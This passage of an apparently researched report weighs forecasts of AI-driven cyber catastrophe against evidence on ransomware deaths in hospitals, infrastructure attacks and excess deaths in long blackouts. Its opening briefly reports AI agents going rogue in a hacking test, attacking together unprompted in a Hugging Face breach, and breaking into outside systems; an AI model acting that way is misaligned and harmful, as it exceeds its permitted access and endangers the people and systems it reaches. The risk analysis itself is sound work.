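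Security experts were divided about the September warning. Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei had given few specifics, and that the OpenAI agents went rogue during a hacking test with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous activity) turned off. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

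Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation (he is not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos), raised the problem of cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap because it needs little beyond the victims' devices, but a swarm of AI agents also needs models and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and somebody has to pay for the computers that run an open model.

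Lee's objection is strong against a swarm in which every hijacked device runs its own AI. It is weaker if agents can steal computing power and leave simple programs on the other devices. Dubber and Lazar imagine agents stealing computing power, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. A swarm also would not need the whole internet to do great damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough for a global effect, and that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage.

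The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for one part of Amodei's argument, that agents can attack together without being told to. It doesn't show that they could keep control of millions of machines after defenders noticed, and his forecast needs evidence that they could. Any claim that such a swarm would kill people also needs evidence that it could get from computers on the internet to the operational technology inside critical infrastructure.

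### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 AI risks, each expert rated only those on which they said they had relevant knowledge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, first assuming no new protections against AI risks and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

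In the category that includes cyberattacks, 84 people claimed expertise. The average estimate for that category was a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 without new protections (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with them. These are averages of personal beliefs, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the whole panel was wrong.

Much depends on the definition of "catastrophic". The table gives the upper three levels for the kinds of harm most relevant to infrastructure.

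| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Example of infrastructure damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power |

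Harm of any one kind could be enough to count as catastrophic, so a $100 billion loss would qualify even if nobody died. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave a different impression by opening with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions", although it gave the fuller definition further down.

Besides cyberattacks, the category covers autonomous weapons and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so an expert could have reached a high figure by thinking mainly about engineered diseases. If the experts were consistent, their figure for deliberate cyberattacks alone would be no higher than 21%, but we can't tell from the study how much lower it would be. AI agents acting without instructions fit better in a separate category, "dangerous capabilities", for which the experts' figure was 21.5%.

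The financial threshold is also a problem, because an expert could predict a catastrophe by adding up ordinary cybercrime, without expecting any exceptional attack. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run because some existing harms exceeded the lower figure. But $100 billion is still only a fifth of the $500 billion estimate for one year of ordinary cybercrime. One anonymous participant argued that cyberattacks already pass the threshold every year, but gave the threshold as $20 billion. The same person compared large AI cyberattacks to earthquakes and thought them "likely recoverable if we prepare", which is close to Johansmeyer's position.

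The scale can also understate the danger. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be a national catastrophe by most standards, but on deaths alone it would only be rated "severe" and would not count toward the 21%.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, that people worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. These biases would all make the figure too high. But the experts answered before the Hugging Face breach, and some might give higher figures now. The estimate also combines hacking with other weapons, and deaths with financial losses, so one would need to separate these before applying it to infrastructure.

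## What cyberattacks have done so far, and the deaths they caused

We can test forecasts like these against the harm that hackers have already done. The best evidence on deaths comes from hospitals, because criminals attack them often and hospitals record who dies. Attacks on power, fuel and water supplies have been much rarer, and there is no well-documented death from one.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

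*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured what happens to patients when ransomware locks a hospital's computers. Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that the idea for the study came from a ransom negotiator on an earlier episode. The negotiator had said that gangs attack wherever they find a weakness, so it is almost impossible to predict where and when they will strike. If the timing is close to random, a sudden rise in deaths when an attack begins is probably due to the attack.

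The team listed 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021, including 74 that hit a total of 163 hospitals. They linked the list to insurance claims from traditional Medicare, the government programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among the attacked hospitals, nothing the team measured, such as patient numbers or death rates, predicted when a hospital would be attacked.

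They then compared two groups of patients at each attacked hospital. One group was still in hospital when staff discovered the attack. The other had come in during the previous five weeks, but their stays had ended before the attack. This comparison would be misleading on its own, because people who are in hospital on any given day tend to have longer stays and to be sicker. The team therefore measured the same gap over the same dates at hospitals that were not under attack, and subtracted it:

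effect = (S − E at attacked hospitals) − (S − E at comparison hospitals)

S is the in-hospital death rate among patients who were still in hospital on the day of the attack, and E is the death rate among patients whose stays had already ended. The team also adjusted for differences such as age, chronic illness and the need for intensive care.

They used two sets of comparison hospitals. The main set contained similar hospitals in the same state, but far enough away that they were unlikely to receive patients from the attacked hospital. The alternative set contained hospitals that gangs attacked at least five weeks later, which probably had similar weaknesses. The table gives the results from Neprash and colleagues' appendix, with confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

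| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Increase during an attack | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 points | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 points | 38% |

For every 100 Medicare patients who were in hospital when an attack began, about one extra patient died there. The main estimate changes little, to 1.18 points, without adjustments for the patient or the type of admission. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, although the first is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

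Neprash and colleagues found that the number of patients at the attacked hospitals fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In an earlier draft of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay reported that revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, and that 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. They also found that deaths among patients already in hospital rose by 36% to 55% in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care.

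In that draft, the team also found no similar increase in deaths when they counted everyone who died within 30 days of the end of a hospital stay. This makes the hospital deaths harder to interpret. Perhaps the attacks delayed discharges, so that some people died in hospital who would otherwise have died at home soon afterwards. In that case, some of the extra hospital deaths were not excess deaths. The attacks may also have hastened the deaths of people who had only weeks to live. Or there may have been a real increase that was too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over 30 days.

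### From a percentage to a number of deaths

The team estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021 (SecureWorld, 2024). Paubox, an email security company, says this estimate comes from an earlier draft of the study. In that draft, the death rate rose by 0.77 or 1.2 percentage points, depending on the comparison hospitals, which implies that about 5,500 Medicare patients were in hospital when the attacks began. Applying the published study's larger effect to the same number of patients gives 70 to 77 deaths. The uncertainty is wider than either range, since the confidence interval for the main result runs from about 20 deaths to about 120.

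These figures leave out many people who could have died:

- **Patients without traditional Medicare.** This includes most people under 65 and older people with private Medicare plans.
- **Patients who arrived after an attack began.** The draft found that deaths among those admitted in the first week rose by 0.43 to 0.54 points. This is less reliable than the main result, because hospitals under attack may admit different kinds of patients.
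- **Patients of clinics and other providers.** About 300 of the 374 attacks did not hit hospitals. The negotiator who inspired the study described a clinic that had to cancel 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments before it paid a ransom of $435,000.
- **Everyone affected since 2021 or outside the United States.**

Another omission is people whom ambulances took to other hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) described a study which found that, during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, emergency departments at two neighbouring hospitals had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed almost all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals lost. Neither the draft nor the published version found a clear increase in deaths at those nearby hospitals. The published estimates of the increase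 range from 0.03 to 0.18 points, and all are consistent with zero. But the nearby hospitals treat many more patients than the attacked ones, so an increase too small to detect could still add a substantial number of deaths.

The total with everyone included is hard to estimate. But even if it were ten times the Medicare figure, or about 750 deaths, it would average about 10 for each of the 74 attacks on hospitals. By the bands earlier in this report, the typical attack would still cause only local harm.

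An older study suggests that some of the harm comes from how hospitals respond to a breach. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Vanderbilt University researchers had found as many as 36 additional deaths a year per 10,000 heart attacks at hospitals that had suffered a data breach. Patients with suspected heart attacks also waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram. The researchers linked the delays to measures hospitals took after a breach, which may have made computers slower to use. This is weaker evidence about hacking than the ransomware study, because the official list of breaches includes incidents such as lost laptops. If the link is causal, though, deaths can continue long after a hospital has restored its computers.

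### Deaths linked to particular attacks

Very few individual deaths have a documented link to a cyberattack, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot.

The best-documented case is the June 3, 2024 attack by a Russian criminal group called Qilin on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and forced hospitals to postpone 1,710 operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*. Hospitals couldn't match blood for transfusions as usual, so they gave type O to everyone, which led to a national shortage.

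A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital announced that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. According to The Independent's *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS*, the trust's safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Pharmacy.biz noted that the trust did not identify the other factors. The investigators had access to the patient's records and no obvious reason to exaggerate, so it is reasonable to believe that the attack contributed to the death. The trust did not say whether the patient would have survived without the attack.

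In May 2026, Japanese police detained a suspect, a 28-year-old Russian who was in Japan on holiday. Japan extradited him to Germany in October. Cluley reported in *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* that German detectives have linked him to the Synnovis attack.

A case in Alabama is more contested. In July 2019, during a ransomware attack on Springhill Memorial Hospital, a baby was born there with the umbilical cord around her neck. She suffered a severe brain injury and died nine months later. Her mother's lawsuit alleged that staff missed the danger because the attack had disabled the screens that normally show babies' heart rates at the nurses' station. SecureWorld describes text messages, submitted to the court, in which the doctor wrote that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readings, and that "this was preventable." The messages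 are strong evidence that the missing screens mattered, but the hospital denied responsibility and the two sides settled, so no court ruled on the cause.

In September 2020, ransomware forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn away ambulances. A 78-year-old woman died after a crew took her to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. Prosecutors considered charging the hackers with negligent homicide but concluded that she had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway. People still often cite the case as the first death from ransomware.

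Counting cases like these will miss nearly all the deaths that the Medicare study detected. About 200 of the study's roughly 5,500 patients would have died in hospital without any attack, and there is no way to tell the extra deaths from those. A doctor can see that a test result came late but can rarely prove that the delay was fatal. The same problem would arise in a long blackout, when most of the people who died would be old or already ill.

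### Attacks on power, fuel, water and refrigeration

Johansmeyer found eight destructive attacks on energy targets among 873 incidents from 2005 to 2023. He used a list of cyber operations, mostly by states, kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The eight include attacks on nuclear sites that may have been part of weapons programmes. Most of the other incidents were spying.

Those eight entries make up less than 1% of the list and average about one every two and a half years. The share is low mainly because of what states choose to do, since they have many more reasons to spy than to break things. The list also omits incidents that victims kept secret, and few entries include the number of people affected.

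The table covers the main attacks on grids and fuel supplies since 2015, along with those on water utilities and refrigeration in 2026.

| Attack | Who was affected | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | 230,000 people lost power | 1 to 6 hours |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv, using about a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | Drivers in the southeastern US, where many filling stations ran dry | 5 days to restart, longer for normal supplies |
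| Ukraine's grid, April 2022 | Nobody (the attack failed, but might have cut power to 2 million) | No outage |
| Ukraine's grid, October 2022 | Not public | Not public |
| Poland's energy sector, December 2025 | No customers lost power or heat | No outage |
| UK power plant, 2026 | No effect on the wider supply | 4 days |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Some towns had changes in water pressure | Not public |
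| Refrigeration in France, October 2026 | About 700 victims, including hundreds of shops | Not public |
| Refrigeration in six European countries, November 2026 | More than 60 shops | Not public |

Ukrainian crews ended the 2015 blackout quickly by driving to the substations and switching the power back on by hand. That worked because the equipment was intact and the staff still knew how to run it manually. The October 2022 attack came during a wave of Russian missile strikes, which makes it hard to tell how much the hacking added.

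The Colonial Pipeline attack is the clearest example of a large disruption that began on office computers. The pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A criminal gang locked data on the company's business network, and the company itself shut down the pipeline because it didn't know how far the intruders had got. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Panic buying then made the resulting fuel shortages worse. The gang didn't touch the operational technology, but it caused far more disruption than the 2015 attackers had.

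In the last days of 2025, hackers broke into about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment at the farms, some of it beyond repair, and operators could no longer manage the sites remotely. But the farms kept generating electricity, and the attempt to wipe the heating plant's computers failed. A successful attack in midwinter could have been dangerous, particularly if its effects had lasted.

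Other attackers have tried to interfere with safety equipment, including those who used the Triton malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. That attack released no chemicals.

In 2026, attacks on equipment became more frequent. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure, including the water systems already under attack. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) found that the disruption so far seemed limited. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The four-day shutdown of the British power plant began around the same time. The Telegraph, which broke that story, attributed the shutdown to hackers backed by Iran, but the type of plant and the devices the intruders reached are unknown.

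The refrigeration attacks affected more sites than any other attack in the table. In October, hackers took control of refrigerators in shops across France and raised the temperature, which spoiled the food. They got in through remote controllers exposed to the internet. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that French officials knew of attacks on several brands of controller, so the hackers did not depend on a flaw in a single product. A second wave three weeks later hit Belgium hardest. Nobody has claimed responsibility for either wave.

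Similar equipment protects things more important than food. On November 2, the day of the second wave, an attack on a refrigeration supplier affected the controls of cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). These attacks are some evidence that ordinary attackers can reach hundreds of physical sites at once. But the sites were poorly protected, and the attackers only had to make a simple change to a thermostat at each one. Attacking a power station or a chemical plant would require much more knowledge.

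### How quickly people repaired shared failures

The widest disruptions have come from software that many organisations share. NotPetya, the malware that cost about $10 billion in 2017, permanently scrambled data, so victims had to rebuild their systems even if they paid the ransom. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The attack had destroyed all but one copy of the database that controlled access to Maersk's network, and that copy survived only because a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect it. The drug maker Merck had to borrow vaccine doses from a US government stockpile because the attack had interrupted production.

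Accidents provide more evidence about speed. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to fix most of the crashed computers one at a time. About 97% were working again within six days. Delta Air Lines took most of that time to recover because the crash had disabled its system for assigning crews to flights.

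The outages of November 2026 were mostly shorter. Skinner describes a Microsoft failure that affected millions of users for a day, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, and interruptions to bank transactions. US officials found no evidence that anyone had caused them deliberately or that they were connected.

These cases suggest that engineers can restore most of a widely used computer system within about a week. Recovery from a deliberate attack of the same breadth would probably take at least that long. CrowdStrike knew what it had done wrong, told its customers how to fix it and had left their data intact. An attacker would hide the cause, might delete the backups and could break in again during repairs. NotPetya did destroy data, but it spread by itself and its makers did not return to interfere with the recovery. None of these failures cut off electricity across a region, so engineers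 had power, phones and transport while they made repairs.

### What a record without mass deaths rules out

As far as is publicly known, no cyberattack, including those of 2026, has killed more than 100 people. Johansmeyer's record of major cyber losses starts in 1998, and about 28 years is too short a period to show that an attack that deadly is very unlikely.

Suppose that each year has the same chance, p, of an attack that kills more than 100 people, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of 28 years without one is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 28 times. A common way to find an upper limit is to ask how large p could be before a clean record had less than a 5% chance:

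(1 − p)^28 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/28 ≈ 11%

Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three". After n years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the annual chance is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 28 years, the exact limit is just over 10%. At that rate, such an attack would happen about once a decade on average, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be about two in three. The past 28 years are also consistent with a chance of zero.

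For a best guess rather than an upper limit, one can use the mathematician Laplace's traditional rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. The rule is 1/(n + 2), which gives about 3% a year. This assumes that every value of p was equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence. With so little data, a different starting assumption can change the estimate severalfold.

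The limit also depends on the count of zero, which may be wrong. In May 2024, ransomware hit Ascension, a US company that then ran about 140 hospitals, and staff lost access to electronic records for weeks. If deaths per hospital matched the average implied by Neprash and colleagues' results, that attack would have killed about 60 patients with traditional Medicare. Including other patients could take the total past 100. This extrapolation is rough, because the attack may not have affected every hospital equally, but it shows that an attack could pass the threshold without anyone noticing. With one such attack in 28 years, the 95% upper limit would rise to about 17% a year.

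A more serious problem is that conditions have changed. Ransomware attacks on US health care providers rose from 43 in 2016 to 91 in 2021, and hospitals, utilities and shops depend far more on connected computers than they did in 1998. If only the past ten years are comparable with today, the upper limit on the annual chance is about 26%. AI could make even those years a poor guide. AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, which would have been impossible a few years earlier. After one year under new conditions, a clean record would rule out only annual chances above 95%.

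Johansmeyer's point about better security supports the opposite conclusion, since more than 90% of the financial losses in his record came between 1998 and 2008. But his argument also depends on a judgement about how conditions have changed. We can't tell from the number of past attacks which trend matters more.

The record is even less useful for judging how bad the worst attack could be, because rare disasters can be many times larger than anything seen in a few decades. In the 28 years before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, no tsunami in that ocean had killed as many as 10,000. The accidental blackout of 2003 already shows that past attacks on power grids were much smaller than what is physically possible.

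## How many people die when the power is out for days or months

No cyberattack has kept a large population without power for more than a few hours, so any estimate of the deaths in a long blackout has to be based on storms, cold weather and engineering failures. These events usually have two death tolls. Officials count the individual deaths they can link to the event. Statisticians estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected over the same period without the event.

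Excess deaths are often several times higher than the official count because, as with ransomware in hospitals, nobody can prove in most cases that the victim would otherwise have lived. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) gives the example of a man who has a fatal heart attack while ambulance drivers are scarce.

### How a blackout kills

A power outage can kill people within hours. On April 28, 2025, a grid failure cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, and officials linked eight deaths to it. Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) describes five of them. In Galicia, an elderly couple and their son ran a generator indoors to power medical equipment, and its carbon monoxide killed all three. In Madrid, a woman died in a fire started by a candle. In Portugal, a 77-year-old woman died when her ventilator's battery ran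 out and emergency help was slow to arrive.

Cold can kill many more. Svitek (2022) reported that the official death count for the Texas freeze of February 2021 was 246, and that close to two-thirds of those people died of hypothermia. Carbon monoxide caused another 8% of the deaths, and fires caused 4%. In hot weather, outages leave people without fans and air conditioning.

Tall buildings add to the danger. The 2003 blackout in New York stopped lifts, as well as water pumps in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Some people were stranded in their apartments. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, found a significant increase in emergency calls for breathing and heart problems and linked it to failed respiratory devices.

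As a blackout goes on, ordinary illness probably becomes the main cause of death. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left homes without electricity for months. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018), Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed households the following winter. Families attributed about a third of the deaths they reported to delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly one in ten directly to the storm. About 14% of households had been unable to get medicines, and almost 10% had had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

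Death certificates fit this account. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared deaths in roughly the six months after the hurricane with deaths in the same months a year earlier. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose by 367, from Alzheimer's disease by 232, from diabetes by 200 and from sepsis by 157. Cancer deaths did not rise, perhaps because worse care takes longer to affect cancer survival.

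Losing water as well as power seems especially dangerous for frail people. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-term residents of Texas nursing homes through the 2021 freeze. It compared the change in death rates at homes that reported outages with the change at homes that didn't. In the second to fifth weeks after the storm, losing both power and water raised the weekly death rate by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.16), roughly doubling the usual rate of about half a percent. Losing only one of the two made no significant difference. The interval is very wide and the homes reported their own outages, but the result suggests that outages can still cause deaths weeks after power returns.

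### When fuel, water and medicine run out

Home ventilators and oxygen machines have small batteries that last only hours, and mobile phone masts often have backup power for only part of a day. Once the masts lose power, people may be unable to call an ambulance. In the most remote parts of Puerto Rico, 8.8% of households told Kishore and colleagues that they had been unable to reach the emergency number.

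Water usually lasts somewhat longer. Many towns store about a day's supply in towers and tanks, and water companies have generators for some of their pumps. Once pressure falls, dirty water can seep into leaking pipes. People then have to boil their tap water, which is difficult without electricity. In Texas, where the cold also burst pipes, almost half of residents lost running water, for an average of more than two days, according to a survey described in Stipes's *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans*.

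Hospitals can run on generators for as long as they have fuel. Under US accreditation rules, they are expected to plan for 96 hours without outside support, but they don't have to store that much fuel. Many would need a delivery within days, but fuel depots and filling stations need electricity to run their pumps.

In a long outage, some patients would lose treatment much sooner than others. Most households have days or weeks of their regular prescriptions, but pharmacies rely on frequent deliveries. Insulin keeps for about four weeks without a refrigerator if the room isn't too hot. Dialysis patients have the least time, because they usually need treatment three times a week and most would die within weeks without it.

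The number of deaths in a long outage depends heavily on outside help, as Puerto Rico's experience shows. Cowan and colleagues note that many of the island's patients with kidney failure depend on one of two sites, each caring for 2,000 to 4,000 people. Yet deaths from end-stage kidney disease rose only from 490 to 556 in the period they studied, so the great majority of patients must have kept receiving dialysis, either on generator power or somewhere else. If fuel and transport had also failed, thousands could have died from kidney failure alone.

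### Blackouts of about a day

The blackout of August 2003 reached New York City at about 4:10 p.m. on a day with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit. Power returned to some neighbourhoods early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in the city during the blackout with the number expected from a model based on records from 1987 to 2005, which accounted for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%), for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The risk of death stayed elevated for the rest of the month, which suggests that the blackout didn't only kill people who would have died within days anyway.

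The Iberian blackout of 2025 was shorter and came in mild weather. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. In Spain, 167 more people died than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% credible interval 28 to 300). Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of these excess deaths. Portugal had no clear increase in deaths.

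The blackout may not have caused all of these deaths. Over the full week, the Spanish excess fell to 72 (interval −202 to 319). The blackout may have killed very frail people a few days before they would have died anyway, or random variation in later days may have hidden a real effect. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval that included zero (−35 to 330). Of the 162 three-day periods it used for comparison, taken from the same season of six different years, 11 had a larger excess, so a rise of this size isn't very unusual.

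### The Texas freeze of 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold raised demand for electricity in Texas and disabled power stations and gas supplies. The grid operator cut power to millions of customers to prevent a complete grid collapse, which could have taken much longer to repair. The state eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated that the real number was about three times higher. Its reporters used deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict how many people would normally die each week, allowing for the season and for population changes. They subtracted that number and the deaths from COVID-19 from the actual total, which left 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20 (95% interval 426 to 978). Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised them, later put the figure at 814 but called it "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022).

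The cold makes it hard to tell how many of these people the blackout killed. Karlinsky found no such excess in neighbouring states where the weather was bad but the power stayed on, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). He concluded that most of the deaths were probably due to the loss of power. The comparison is good evidence that the cold alone would have killed far fewer people. The same blackout in April might also have killed fewer than 700, because a house without heating is much less dangerous in mild weather.

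The number of people affected is also uncertain. In the survey that Stipes describes, 69% of Texans lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours. It covered counties with 91.5% of the state's population, according to the University of Houston's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*. Texas had about 29 million people, which implies that about 18 million lost power in the surveyed counties. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* puts the number affected at roughly 12 million.

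### Why estimates for Hurricane Maria differ

Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is the best-studied case of a modern society without power for months. Kishore and colleagues found that the average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 without water between the hurricane and the end of 2017. The government's official death toll stayed at 64 for months, but every serious estimate since has been far higher.

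Most of these estimates use death records. *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* (Rivera and Rolke, 2019) uses daily records and lets the hurricane's effect change from month to month. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) gives two estimates for the same six months, one of which accounts for the many people who left the island.

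| Estimate | Method | Period | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spagat and van Weezel | Monthly records | September to October 2017 | 910 | 440 to 1,390 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, ignoring departures | Death records | September 2017 to February 2018 | 1,191 | 836 to 1,544 |
| Rivera and Rolke | Daily records | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | 1,318 | 1,069 to 1,568 |
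| Cowan and colleagues | Comparison with the previous year | September 13, 2017 to March 31, 2018 | 1,650 | Not given |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, allowing for departures | Death records | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |
| Kishore and colleagues | Household survey | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |

The survey gave the highest and least precise figure. Kishore and colleagues visited 3,299 households with 9,522 members, who reported 38 deaths after the hurricane. Each reported death represented about 350 across the island, so ten fewer would have lowered the estimate by about 3,500. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, and correcting for this and for household size raised the estimate to 5,740. A survey was a reasonable substitute for the death records, which the researchers couldn't get at the time, but the later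 records are better evidence.

The other estimates differ mostly in how they account for people who left the island. When the population shrinks, fewer deaths are expected, so the same number of actual deaths implies a larger excess. Rivera and Rolke estimated that the island had lost 6.5% of its people by the end of December. Those who remained were dying at a rate 6.4% above normal that month. But they compared the deaths with the number expected if nobody had left, so the two changes almost cancelled out and December added only 25 deaths to their total. Applying their monthly increases in the death rate to the people who stayed would give roughly 1,600 excess deaths by the end of the year instead of 1,318.

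This correction is much smaller than the one that produced 2,975, the figure from the government-commissioned study. The two estimates by Santos-Burgoa and colleagues differ by 1,784 deaths, about 12% of the deaths Puerto Rico would normally have in those six months. Departures seem unlikely to have lowered expected deaths by that much if the island lost only about 6.5% of its population, particularly since those who left were mostly young. In the household survey, people who had left and not returned had a median age of 25. The flight data behind the 6.5% are only a rough guide to migration, but unless they are badly wrong, 2,975 is probably too high as a count of deaths on the island.

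The lower estimates may also miss some deaths. Spagat and van Weezel found a clear excess only in September and October, but Rivera and Rolke found a smaller one in November using daily data. Excess deaths also occurred among Puerto Ricans who had moved to the mainland, according to the University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria*. Cowan and colleagues cite a review of the estimates, which concluded that there may have been 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths after allowing for people who left the island. A range of about 1,300 to 3,000 seems fair, with the lower half somewhat more likely for deaths on the island itself.

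### Applying the rates to 100 million people

The table divides excess deaths by the number of people affected, then applies that rate to a blackout affecting 100 million people, about twice as many as lost power in 2003. The Iberian row adds the estimates for Spain and Portugal. The Puerto Rican rows use a population of 3.34 million, nearly all of whom lost power.

| Event | Excess deaths | People affected | Deaths per million | Deaths among 100 million |
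|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, 2025 | 173 | 55 million | 3 | 300 |
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 11 | 1,100 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 18 million | 38 | 3,800 |
| Puerto Rico, first 11 days | 449 | 3.34 million | 135 | 13,500 |
| Puerto Rico, to December (Rivera and Rolke) | 1,318 | 3.34 million | 395 | 39,500 |
| Puerto Rico, to February (Santos-Burgoa and colleagues) | 2,975 | 3.34 million | 891 | 89,000 |

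The estimate in each row is very uncertain. If only 12 million Texans lost power, the Texas rate would imply 5,900 deaths instead of 3,800. Combining the statistical uncertainty with both population figures gives a range of about 2,300 to 8,200 deaths. The household survey in Puerto Rico would imply 139,000 deaths, with an interval from 24,000 to 255,000.

About 2,400 people die on an ordinary day in a population of 100 million with Spain's death rate. An outage that killed people at the New York rate would add less than half a day's normal deaths. These would be spread over a huge area and might go unnoticed until someone analysed the records. The highest figure in the table equals more than five weeks of normal deaths.

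### Why the rates may not transfer

The New York figure comes from one dense city on a hot day, and power returned before most reserves ran out, so it is weak evidence of how many people would die in a blackout that lasts for weeks. It also may not apply to the other 40 million or so people who lost power in 2003, many of whom lived in low buildings and still had running water.

The Texas rate depends heavily on the season. An attacker could wait for dangerous weather, so it is reasonable to assume severe cold or heat for an upper bound, even though this would overstate the deaths in an average blackout.

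The death rate after Hurricane Maria may be too high for a cyberattack on a richer region. Besides cutting the power, the storm destroyed homes, blocked roads and brought down phone networks, and a cyberattack would not do most of this damage. Subtracting the deaths that families blamed directly on the storm would lower the rate by only about a tenth. But damaged roads and clinics also contributed to the delays in medical care, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the blackout. Puerto Rico is also poorer than most of the United States, and Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found the largest relative increase in deaths in its least developed municipalities.

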